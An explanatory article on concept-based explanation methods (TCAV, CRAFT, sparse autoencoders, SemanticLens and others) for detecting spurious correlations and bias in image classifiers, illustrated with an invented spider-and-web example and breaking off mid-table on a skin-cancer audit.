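# Detecting Model Bias with Concept-Based Explanations

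## Concepts, spurious correlations and the spider's web

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for finding out which human-understandable properties, such as "striped", "snow" or "eight legs", contribute to a machine-learning model's output. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make models' decisions clear to people. One use of these methods is to look for bias. A model can reach the right answer by relying on a property that should not affect the decision, and it will then go wrong when that property is missing. Most of the work so far concerns models that classify images.

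### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "spider", "beetle" and "butterfly". The label with the highest score is its answer. Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks. The pixel values pass through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

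A hidden layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. Many image networks slide the same small detector, called a filter, across the whole picture, which gives a map of activations instead of a single number.

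A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It runs labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure specifies which properties of a picture the network should use, so people have to work out afterwards which ones it does use.

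A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, gives two definitions in use. Under the more common one, a concept is any notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". The narrower one also requires the feature to be important for the model's decision. Bias detection needs the wider definition, because the investigator is trying to find out whether a concept matters to the decision.

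To look for a concept, an investigator has to link its name to something in the network. Investigators usually define the concept with a probe dataset, a set of example pictures labelled as with or without the concept. A single neuron or filter may correspond to the concept, but networks tend to spread information over many neurons, so the standard choice is a direction in the space of a whole layer's activations, called a concept activation vector (CAV).

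### Where a model looks and what it sees there

Heatmaps are an older but still common kind of explanation. A heatmap colours the parts of a picture by their importance to the model's decision, but it doesn't show what the model detected in those parts.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape had counted, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. They then broke the same decision down by filter and looked at the pictures for which each filter mattered most. A dotted texture, found mainly on the bird's torso, contributed most.

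Concepts can also explain a model's mistake. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, examined a network that labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A heatmap did not explain the error, but their concept analysis identified "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they clear snow.

Some evidence suggests that concept explanations help people find bias. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked people to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected a prediction. When the border had an effect, people with concept explanations noticed it in 89.1% of cases, compared with 74.9% for people with Grad-CAM, the best of the four heatmap methods in the study. When the border had no effect, people with concept explanations correctly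 said so in 72.6% of cases, compared with 52.6% for Grad-CAM and 50% for guessing. They therefore still saw an influence that wasn't there in more than a quarter of these cases. Fel and colleagues found a significant gain in two of their three test scenarios.

Newer methods give both kinds of information at once. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) produces maps that show where each concept appears in the picture and how it contributes to the prediction.

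### The spider's web

In this illustration, which uses invented figures, a classifier sorts photographs into "spider" and "beetle". The training set holds 1,000 photographs of each animal. A web is visible in 900 of the spider photographs and 20 of the beetle photographs. Spiders are often photographed in their webs because they are easy to find there and sit still.

The rule "a web means a spider" gets 1,880 of these 2,000 pictures right, or 94%, without using the animal at all. Training rewards only lower error, so it rewards relying on the web. The web is also easier to learn, because it is a large, regular pattern of bright lines, whereas legs are thin, fold up and overlap. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call this preference simplicity bias: when several cues predict the label, networks tend to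 settle on one that is simple to fit, such as a background texture or a watermark, and ignore more complex features that bear on the task. The web rule fails on only 120 training pictures. These may not correct it, because a network can memorise a group that small, as Delzer and Bender point out, and keep its shortcut for everything else.

The link between web and label is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but not reliably where people will use the model. For example, a jumping spider on a kitchen wall has no web around it, and a beetle can get caught in a web.

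Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem. Developers usually hold back part of their collection as a test set before training, then count how many of its pictures the finished model gets right. Because the test set comes from the same collection, nine in ten of its spiders are also in webs. If the classifier recognises 99% of spiders with a web and 40% of those without one, it will recognise 93.1% of the spiders in the test set. In people's houses, where perhaps one photographed spider in ten is in a web, it will recognise 45.9%.

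Searching the model's test errors may not help either. Choi and Lim (2025), in their paper on *ConceptScope*, a tool for auditing image collections, note that this approach misses a bias when the test set contains no counterexamples, in this case spiders without webs.

Skews of this size occur in real data. Researchers have long used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to train and compare image classifiers. According to Choi and Lim, about 75% of its pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater, although the animal spends nearly all its life at sea. They also sorted ImageNet's test pictures by how strongly each showed the features of its class and the class's usual setting. Across 34 models, accuracy tended to be highest where both were strong, lower where only the setting was weak, and lowest where both were weak. Pictures with an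 unusual setting may also be harder to classify for other reasons, so the missing setting may not explain the whole drop.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes that neither scaling up models nor self-supervised training, in which a model learns from data without human labels, inherently solves the problem of spurious correlations.

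### Clever Hans

This failure is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with his hoof. A thirteen-person commission examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions and found that he got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was watching for small, involuntary changes in posture that told him when to stop tapping. The commission had good reason to be impressed, because this cue was always present in an ordinary performance.

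Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found the same pattern in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 images. The classifier was a Fisher vector model rather than a neural network. Its test accuracy on horses was excellent, but its heatmaps centred on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a previously unnoticed source tag. Cutting out the tag markedly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

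Medical data have produced similar cases. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites an experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 classifiers did just as well on chest X-rays with the lungs covered.

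### Reading a concept result

Dataset bias is a skew in the data, such as most spider photographs showing a web, while model bias is a model's reliance on an unwanted concept, whether or not that reliance comes from the data. The horse pictures show why the two need separate names. Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same images, and its decisions barely changed when they cut out the tag. The same skewed dataset had therefore produced one model that relied on the tag and another that did not. By contrast, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled pictures of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". Because such features carried over between models, the researchers mainly blamed the design of the training set.

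Concept activation is how strongly a concept is present in the model's internal representation of an input, while concept relevance is how much the concept contributes to a particular output. Achtibat and colleagues found a filter that reacted to the buttons in a picture of a remote control but was relevant to the label "typewriter keyboard", not "remote control". Similarly, a spider classifier may contain a filter that responds to every web without affecting the "spider" score, which would not be a bias.

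These terms let an investigator compare the concepts a model uses with the ones it should use. A concept is expected for a class if someone who knows the task says the model should use it for that class. In the table, "active" means that a concept both appears in the activations and contributes to the output (there are several formulas for measuring this).

| | Active for "spider" | Inactive for "spider" |
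|---|---|---|
| **Expected**, e.g. "eight legs" | Normal use | Possible gap in the data |
| **Not expected**, e.g. "web" | Possible bias | Nothing to report |

The lower row covers unwanted concepts, which the model uses although it should not, and unexpected concepts, which nobody has judged yet because they are on neither the list of valid concepts nor the list of spurious ones. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, sort a model's concepts this way, into valid, spurious and unexpected. They point out that an audit that looks only for concepts somebody thought of in advance leaves the rest of the model unexamined.

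The lists apply to one class at a time. ImageNet has six spider classes and a separate "spider web" class, according to the list of labels in *SpiderNets* (2025), a study of models that predict people's fear of spider pictures. For the "spider web" class, the web is the right thing to look for. Achtibat and colleagues found a single filter that responded to watermarks in pictures of safes and whistles and to threads in pictures of webs. Deleting it to stop the model from relying on watermarks might well make the model worse at recognizing webs. Whether a web is fair evidence for "spider" is also debatable.

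Every entry in the table is a hypothesis that still needs testing. If "web" is active, the model may be biased, or most of the example pictures of webs may have included spiders, in which case the score partly measures spiders. If "eight legs" is inactive, the legs may be hard to see in the photographs, but there are other possible causes. Even "normal use" is provisional, since a model can use the legs a little while relying much more on the web.

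People's judgement is another source of error. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared the original's background, this suggested that the AI relied on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned that too much similarity casts doubt on whether an AI will cope with other images. Even so, 40 participants rated the AI about the same either way, 14 preferred the constant background, and only 5 preferred a varied one.

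A more direct test is to change the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. For the spider classifier, that means painting webs out of spider photographs and adding them to beetle photographs. If removing webs lowers the "spider" score and adding them raises it, while similar edits to other parts of the background have little effect, the results support the suspicion of bias.

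## How concept scores are computed for a class

Editing photographs to add or remove webs is slow, and the edits can leave traces that themselves affect the classifier. Concept methods run a similar test by changing the network's activations instead of the image's pixels.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into two steps. Concept extraction links each concept to something in the network's activations. Importance estimation then measures how much the concept affects a class's score. The second step separates relevance from activation. In the paper's example, "grass" may account for much of a network's activity on a photograph of a St Bernard, although the network may not need it to recognise the dog.

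For both steps, the investigator usually chooses one hidden layer and treats the network as two halves. The lower half turns a picture into a list of activations, *a*. The upper half turns *a* into a raw score for each class, which the network then converts to a probability. The raw score for the class under study is written *h(a)*.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It needs a trained network, pictures of the class, pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. The concept need not be one of the network's labels, and its pictures need not come from the training data. The calculation has four steps:

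1. Run the concept pictures and the random pictures through the lower half of the network and record their activations.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. It finds a flat boundary between them. The CAV, written *v*, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the concept's side, with its length set to 1.
3. For each picture of the class, compute the directional derivative *S* = ∇*h(a)* · *v*. The gradient ∇*h(a)* lists how fast the class score changes as each activation increases. Multiplying it by *v*, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a tiny step towards the concept.
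4. Divide the number of class pictures with a positive *S* by the total number of class pictures. The result is the TCAV score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the spider classifier has a layer with only two neurons, the CAV for "web" is (0.6, 0.8), and the first of four spider photographs has the gradient (1, 0.5). The dot product of the gradient and the CAV is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0.

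| Photograph | Gradient of the "spider" score | Product with the web CAV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.46 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.3) | −0.36 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.44 |

Three of the four products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score close to 1 means the concept shifts the classification towards the class, a low score means it has a strong negative effect, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested the concept "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The score was clearly higher for the dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes.

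Any set of pictures produces a CAV, even if they have nothing in common, so a single score is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an ImageNet classifier, for example, "dotted" scored high for "zebra" but failed the test. Another check is to replace the concept's pictures with random ones and see whether the real concept scores differently. If random sets also scored around 0.75 for "spider", the web result would be meaningless. With only four photographs, a sign change in one product would move the score by 0.25, so a real test needs far more photographs.

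Researchers have since found quicker ways to compute a CAV. One subtracts the average activations of the other pictures from those of the concept pictures. *FastCAV* (2025) uses a similar subtraction and reports that it produces TCAV explanations similar to those from the original method.

TCAV's main limitation is that it can test only concepts for which someone has collected pictures. Its result also depends on the chosen layer, and *E-TCAV* (2026) points to disagreement between layers. The CAV itself can also be unreliable.

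### The size of the effect

The score of 0.75 is the fraction of products that are positive, regardless of their size. If every product in the table were a thousand times smaller, the web would have almost no influence, but the score would still be 0.75. The score also does not mean that 75% of the photographs show a web, or that the web accounts for 75% of the decision. A photograph with no web gets a positive product if a little more "web" in its activations would raise the "spider" score.

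One way to include the size is to average the products. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) calls this average the magnitude TCAV score. For the four photographs it is 0.385, and for products a thousand times smaller it is 0.000385. However, positive and negative products can cancel out, and a few large ones can dominate the average.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. It multiplies *S* by a chosen number α and applies the cumulative normal distribution to the result. This is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With α = 1, the four products become votes of 0.84, 0.68, 0.36 and 0.67, which average 0.64. If the products were a thousand times smaller, the average would be 0.50, the value for no effect. Graded votes also make the score more stable. When a concept has little influence,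 its products lie close to zero, so a small error in the CAV can flip their signs and reverse the yes-or-no votes. Schnoor and colleagues show that collecting more pictures doesn't solve this problem for the original score.

All three versions use derivatives, which describe a very small change. They may not predict what happens when the web disappears altogether.

### Active but not relevant

A concept can have a high activation and no relevance at all. Take the same web CAV, (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph with activations (4, 3). Their product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, which measures how strongly the layer represents the web. Now suppose that two classifiers share this layer but calculate the "spider" score from it differently, again with invented numbers:

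- Classifier A: 1 × first activation + 0.5 × second activation
- Classifier B: 0.8 × first activation − 0.6 × second activation

To weaken the web by 2 units, the investigator subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations, which leaves (2.8, 1.4).

| | Web activation | "Spider" score, classifier A | "Spider" score, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 4.8 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Web weakened | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

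Both classifiers detect the web equally well, but only A relies on it. The derivatives reflect this difference. The dot product of the gradient and the CAV is 1.0 for A and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for B.

The absence of a web would not make classifier B worse at recognizing a spider on a kitchen wall. An investigator who measured only activation would still report a bias in both classifiers, so a claim of bias needs evidence of relevance.

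Schnoor and colleagues point out that TCAV gives separate numbers for whether the network encodes a concept and whether its prediction depends on that concept. The first is the accuracy of the linear classifier in step 2, and the second comes from the directional derivatives. A high accuracy for "web" would therefore not be evidence of bias.

The same contrast occurs in networks trained on real pictures. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained two skin-cancer classifiers in *ICON decomposition*. They trained one on pictures without a microscope artefact, and the other on a set in which they had inserted the artefact into 40% of the melanoma pictures, so that it learned to use the artefact as a shortcut. They then ran both networks on test pictures that included the artefact and measured how much of the variation in each layer the artefact explained. Both networks encoded it in their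 early layers. The clean network had filtered it out by the fourth layer before the output, but in the other network it still explained a large share of the final score. An investigator who looked only at an early layer could have concluded that both networks were biased.

### Biases that TCAV found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were expected, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others pointed to bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race, which confirmed an earlier finding by other researchers. The paper shows these scores in bar charts without exact values. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. Earlier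 researchers had noticed the same link when they generated a picture from what a network had learned about dumbbells, and it included an arm holding one.

To compute a relative score, the investigator trains the linear classifier to separate the concept from related concepts, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random pictures. A high relative score means that moving from dots and meshes towards stripes raises the model's "zebra" score. Comparing stripes with other concepts could give a different result.

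Kim and colleagues also tested the method where they could check its results. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of misleading captions. To find out which cue a network had learned, they removed the captions and measured its accuracy, which would drop if it had relied on them. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption. The accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image both rose with the share of misleading captions. Heatmaps were much less helpful. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from these networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

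TCAV helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases one level too high. It showed that the network's "mild" score was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next level. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would want the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

### Factorising activations into concepts

Unsupervised methods take a trained network and a set of pictures from one class, and search the activations for recurring patterns. People then name the patterns. These methods do not need concept pictures.

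Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) developed an early version, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE cuts each picture into segments at three levels of detail, enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture and runs it through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards segments that fit poorly in their group and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. In their tests, 50 pictures per class were enough.

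For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted segments at random onto a blank image, and jerseys alone seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball". Like the spider's web, the jersey is a common part of the scene that the network learned to use as evidence for the object.

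ACE puts each segment into a single group, so it cannot describe a segment that shows both a web and a leg. CRAFT, the method that Fel and colleagues used to explain the "shovel" error, allows mixtures. It starts from pictures that the network assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly, because leaving out the mistakes could hide a bias. It cuts crops from these pictures and records their activations as the rows of a table, *A*. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, with no negative numbers in them, that minimise the squared error in

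*A* ≈ *U* *W*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept vector, which has the same role as a CAV. Each row of *U* contains the strength of each concept in one crop. The algorithm improves *U* while holding *W* fixed, then improves *W* while holding *U* fixed, and repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

In an invented example with three neurons, the factorisation finds the concept vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). An investigator looks at the crops where each vector is strongest and names the vectors "web" and "leg". A crop with activations (4, 3, 1) is then 2 parts "web" and 1 part "leg", since 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 1).

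Because no number is negative, concepts can add to each other but not cancel out, which tends to produce recognisable parts of a scene. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the technique with principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers. On ResNet50, the non-negative version rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately (a relative error of 0.57 versus 0.54). But it was much more consistent when they repeated it on different subsets of the pictures.

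The numbers in *U* measure activation, so CRAFT calculates relevance separately. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random factor between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs them through the upper half of the network. After many repetitions, it calculates each concept's total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the class score that the concept causes, alone or in combination with others.

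Suppose each part of "web" adds 0.5 to the "spider" score and each part of "leg" adds 2. In the crop above, the web contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the leg contributes 1 × 2 = 2. Variance grows with the square of the contribution, so the ratio of the variances is 1 to 4, and the Sobol indices are 0.2 for "web" and 0.8 for "leg". The web is twice as active as the leg but much less relevant. A Sobol index does not show direction, so a concept that lowers the "spider" score can have as high an index as one that raises it.

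Fel and colleagues tested whether concept-based explanations could help people spot a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves. Participants studied a few of its decisions, then predicted its answers to new pictures. Over three sessions, people predicted 90.6% to 97.3% of the answers correctly with CRAFT explanations, compared with 68.8% to 72.7% with ACE and 55.7% to 66.2% with no explanation. CRAFT did not help people understand why a classifier confused two species of fox, and those who used it did slightly worse than those with no explanation.

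Factorisation can also miss what the network uses, because it keeps the patterns that explain most of the activations, and a small pattern that it leaves out may determine the output. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *FACE*. They took pictures that a network had classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximation and let the network finish the calculation. For the class "train", only 40% of the answers were still correct. Their own method adds a penalty whenever the approximation changes the network's prediction, and it kept all the answers correct. The two methods also explained pictures of rabbits differently, with CRAFT ranking the head first and *FACE* ranking the fur first.

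Researchers still use the technique to look for bias. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) applied it to classifiers they had trained on deliberately skewed data. In one dataset, 95% of the training pictures showed water birds on water and land birds on land. The factorisation reliably produced a concept made up mainly of background, as long as they asked for at least ten concepts and used crops of about 50 pixels. The results were weaker for a hair-colour classifier whose training data linked blond hair with gender. No concept had a correlation above 0.4 with the gender labels. Vitry and colleagues suggest that factorisation at a single scale captures such a high-level attribute poorly, and that the small share of blond people in the data may have made this worse.

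### Single neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A third approach names each unit of a network. For single neurons or filters, it uses pictures in which people have outlined the concepts. The investigator compares each outline with the area where the filter is active. If a filter is active at 50 positions, the outline of a web covers 60, and 40 positions belong to both, the two areas together cover 70 positions and the overlap is 40/70, or 0.57. The filter with the greatest overlap gets the name "web". Network Dissection, which Delzer and Bender list among the important methods for describing a whole model, links units to concepts in this way.

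A filter's name may describe only part of what it does, as with the filter that responded to both watermarks and the threads of webs. A concept can also be spread over many neurons, in which case no single filter matches it well.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such mixtures. It rewrites the activations of a layer as a few active features from a large set. One common form computes

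*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*a* − *b*₂) + *b*₁), and then *â* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The first formula calculates a value for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the features that remain. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to make *â* as close as possible to *a*. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of models that detect hazards on construction sites, used four times as many features as the layer had activations and kept 32 active at a time. To find the features for "worker" and "excavator", the researchers ranked all features by how well their activation separated pictures with the label from pictures without it, then checked the top-ranked features on new pictures. Where no labels exist, an investigator can name a feature by looking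 at the pictures that activate it most. Dreyer and colleagues' SemanticLens automates this step.

These procedures only establish what a feature responds to. To estimate its relevance to a class, an investigator can multiply its activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, or switch the feature off and see what changes. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) showed how much this distinction matters, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they chose the ten concepts with the strongest connections to the class and fixed them at their average values. The accuracy of CLIP, a widely used vision model, fell from 60% to 22%. When they instead chose the ten concepts most often active together with the class's features, accuracy fell only to 50%. In a second model, DINO, accuracy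 fell from 76% to 62% with the first method and to 72% with the second. How often a concept appears alongside a class is therefore a poor guide to whether the model relies on it.

Sparse features can miss a concept because the activations rebuilt from them are never a perfect copy, so some information the network uses may not appear in any feature. They can also miss a concept if nobody can name the relevant feature, or if a name based on the feature's strongest examples doesn't fit its weaker ones.

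### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built into it, unlike the methods so far, which examine a finished network. To train one, developers need pictures labeled with both the class and every concept, such as "spider, eight legs, web". The first part of the model predicts how strongly each concept is present, with one unit per concept. The second part predicts the class from those values alone.

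The second part is often a simple weighted sum, so each concept's contribution is easy to see. In a hypothetical model, the "spider" score is 2 × "eight legs" + 1.5 × "web" − 3 × "hard wing cases". For one photograph, the first part gives these concepts values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, respectively.

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution to "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight legs | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
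| Web | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Hard wing cases | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |

The total score is 2.7. Setting "web" to 0 lowers it to 1.5, so the model's reliance on the web is easy to measure and test. If the weight for "web" were 0, the concept could be active without affecting the score.

This design requires labelling every training picture with concepts, which is expensive, and the list of concepts may leave out something the task requires. Lee and colleagues also describe a problem called leakage, in which the concept units carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. For instance, a unit called "eight legs" might respond partly to webs, and the weights would then look sound even though the model was biased. The explanation also applies only to the new bottleneck model, not to an existing classifier.

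Some newer versions avoid part of this work. Schnoor and colleagues mention bottlenecks that developers can add to a finished network without retraining it. The method in *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) needs no concept labels. It finds between 6 and 16 concepts by non-negative factorisation of a finished network's activations, then trains a new classifier on them. People still have to work out what each concept means, and if a concept combined a spider with its web, it would be hard to tell which of the two the classifier uses.

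## Checking a class against a list of expected concepts

Concept scores show which concepts a classifier uses, but someone has to decide which ones it should use before calling any of them a bias. One way to do this is to list valid and spurious concepts for a class in advance, then check which of them the model relies on. For "spider", the valid list might include "eight legs" and "round abdomen", and the spurious list "web" and "window frame".

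TCAV can test such a list one entry at a time. SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, instead looks for the entry that best fits each of the network's neurons, which also reveals neurons that fit no entry. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the method in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German research institute that developed it.

### How SemanticLens matches neurons to descriptions

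The procedure relies on a vision-language model such as CLIP. This kind of model turns both pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers), and gives similar vectors to a picture and a text that describes it. The audit has five steps:

1. For each neuron in a layer, find the 30 pictures that activate it most, and crop each one to the part that matters to the neuron.
2. Run the crops through the vision-language model and average the 30 vectors. Averaging smooths out accidental background in single crops.
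3. Run each entry on the two lists through the same model as text, for example "an image of curved horns".
4. Compare the neuron's vector with each text vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. Measure the neuron's relevance to the class with the method of Achtibat and colleagues, which passes the class score back through the network and credits each neuron with its share.

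The words "an image of" fit almost any picture, so even a wrong description gets some similarity. Dreyer and colleagues therefore subtract the neuron's similarity to an empty prompt, which is the same template with no concept in it. For a neuron *n*, the valid score is

*a*(valid) = max [*s*(*t*, *n*) − *s*(empty, *n*)]

where *s* is the cosine similarity and the maximum runs over all descriptions *t* on the valid list. The spurious score uses the same formula with the spurious list. Because of the maximum, one good match is enough, and adding entries to a list can raise a neuron's score but never lower it.

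Here are four neurons from the spider classifier, with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Best valid match | Best spurious match | Empty prompt | Valid score | Spurious score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 (eight legs) | 0.19 (web) | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.20 (eight legs) | 0.29 (web) | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.26 (eight legs) | 0.27 (web) | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 9% |
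| 4 | 0.24 (round abdomen) | 0.25 (web) | 0.27 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 15% |

Neuron 1 is valid and neuron 2 is spurious. Neuron 3 matches both lists, perhaps because it responds to spiders sitting in webs. Neuron 4 is unexpected because, although its similarity of 0.25 to "web" is higher than some others in the table, its similarity to an empty prompt is higher still. In an ideal model, every relevant neuron would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious score.

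This procedure often gives neurons imprecise names. To test the names, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 pictures of each possible label and checked how strongly a neuron responded to pictures of its own label compared with the others. For ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, labels taken from ImageNet's class names scored 0.75, while random labels scored 0.06. An audit list consists mostly of finer concepts, such as parts, colours and textures. Labels from a set of 1,344 concepts of this kind scored only 0.45, compared with 0.09 for random labels.

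### Oxen, carts and palm trees

The main example in the SemanticLens paper is how ResNet50v2 recognises an ox. The valid list has 16 entries, nearly all of which describe the animal's body or coat, such as "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "short, rough fur". The spurious list has 19 entries, including "palm tree", "cart", "Indian person", "savanna", "mud" and "copyright watermark". Dreyer and colleagues examined the last hidden layer and ignored neurons whose relevance to "ox" stayed below 2.8% on every test picture.

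Some of the remaining neurons matched valid entries, including curved horns and rough fur. Others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people. These matches arise because some of the ox pictures show farmers ploughing a field and others have palm trees in the background. Each neuron's relevance figure is the highest it reached on any picture, so the figures show that the model can rely heavily on a palm tree, but not how often it does.

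To test these matches, the researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make scenes that contained spurious concepts but were not meant to contain an ox. They then used the AUC to compare the model's "ox" scores for these scenes with its scores for real ox photographs. The AUC is the share of pairs of one real photograph and one generated scene in which the real photograph gets the higher score. An AUC of 1 means the model always separates the two, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

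The AUC was above 0.98 when the scene contained a single spurious concept, so the model hardly ever mistook a palm tree alone for an ox. The AUC fell to 0.91 when the scene combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, and the model ranked "ox" among its top five of 1,000 classes for more than half of these scenes. Testing one concept at a time would have missed most of this effect.

A second classifier, VGG-16, provides a check on the audit. Its relevant neurons matched carts and savanna, but not palm trees. Dreyer and colleagues generated scenes of an Indian person pulling a cart, some set in a savanna and others under palm trees. The savanna scenes brought the AUC below 0.9 for both models, whereas the palm trees affected ResNet50v2 much more than VGG-16, as expected from the audit. One weakness of such tests is that an image generator that has learned to associate carts with oxen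 might add ox-like shapes to a cart scene, so someone has to look through the images.

### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues then checked 26 other ImageNet classes, ranging from "red fox" to "soap dispenser". In every class, at least one relevant neuron matched no valid concept, and the model used some spurious or background feature. It used snow to recognise "shovel" and a child to recognise "screwdriver". For "steel drum", it used a neuron that responded to dark-skinned people. The researchers accept that a network may have neurons for particular groups of people, but they see a possible fairness problem when it uses such a neuron to recognise an object.

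For these classes, they published only lists of valid concepts, usually with about 15 entries. A neuron with a low score may therefore respond to the background, or to a real part of the object that nobody listed. Some of the lists also include context. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", the list for "pier" includes "open water view", and the list for "harvestman", an eight-legged relative of the spider, includes "resting on leaves". A snow neuron could count as valid for "red fox" even though snow counted as a background feature for "shovel". The finding that no class was fully aligned therefore depends partly on how complete and strict the lists were. Individual findings, such as the child for "screwdriver", are easier to judge because anyone can look at the pictures.

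### A skin-cancer classifier

In some fields, experts have already listed what to look for. Dermatologists, for example, use the ABCDE rule to spot melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. Dreyer and colleagues turned the rule into text descriptions and used them to audit a VGG-16 network that sorts close-up skin photographs into "melanoma" and "other".

| Letter | Warning sign | One of the descriptions |
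|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | asymmetric lesion |
| B | Border | ragged border |
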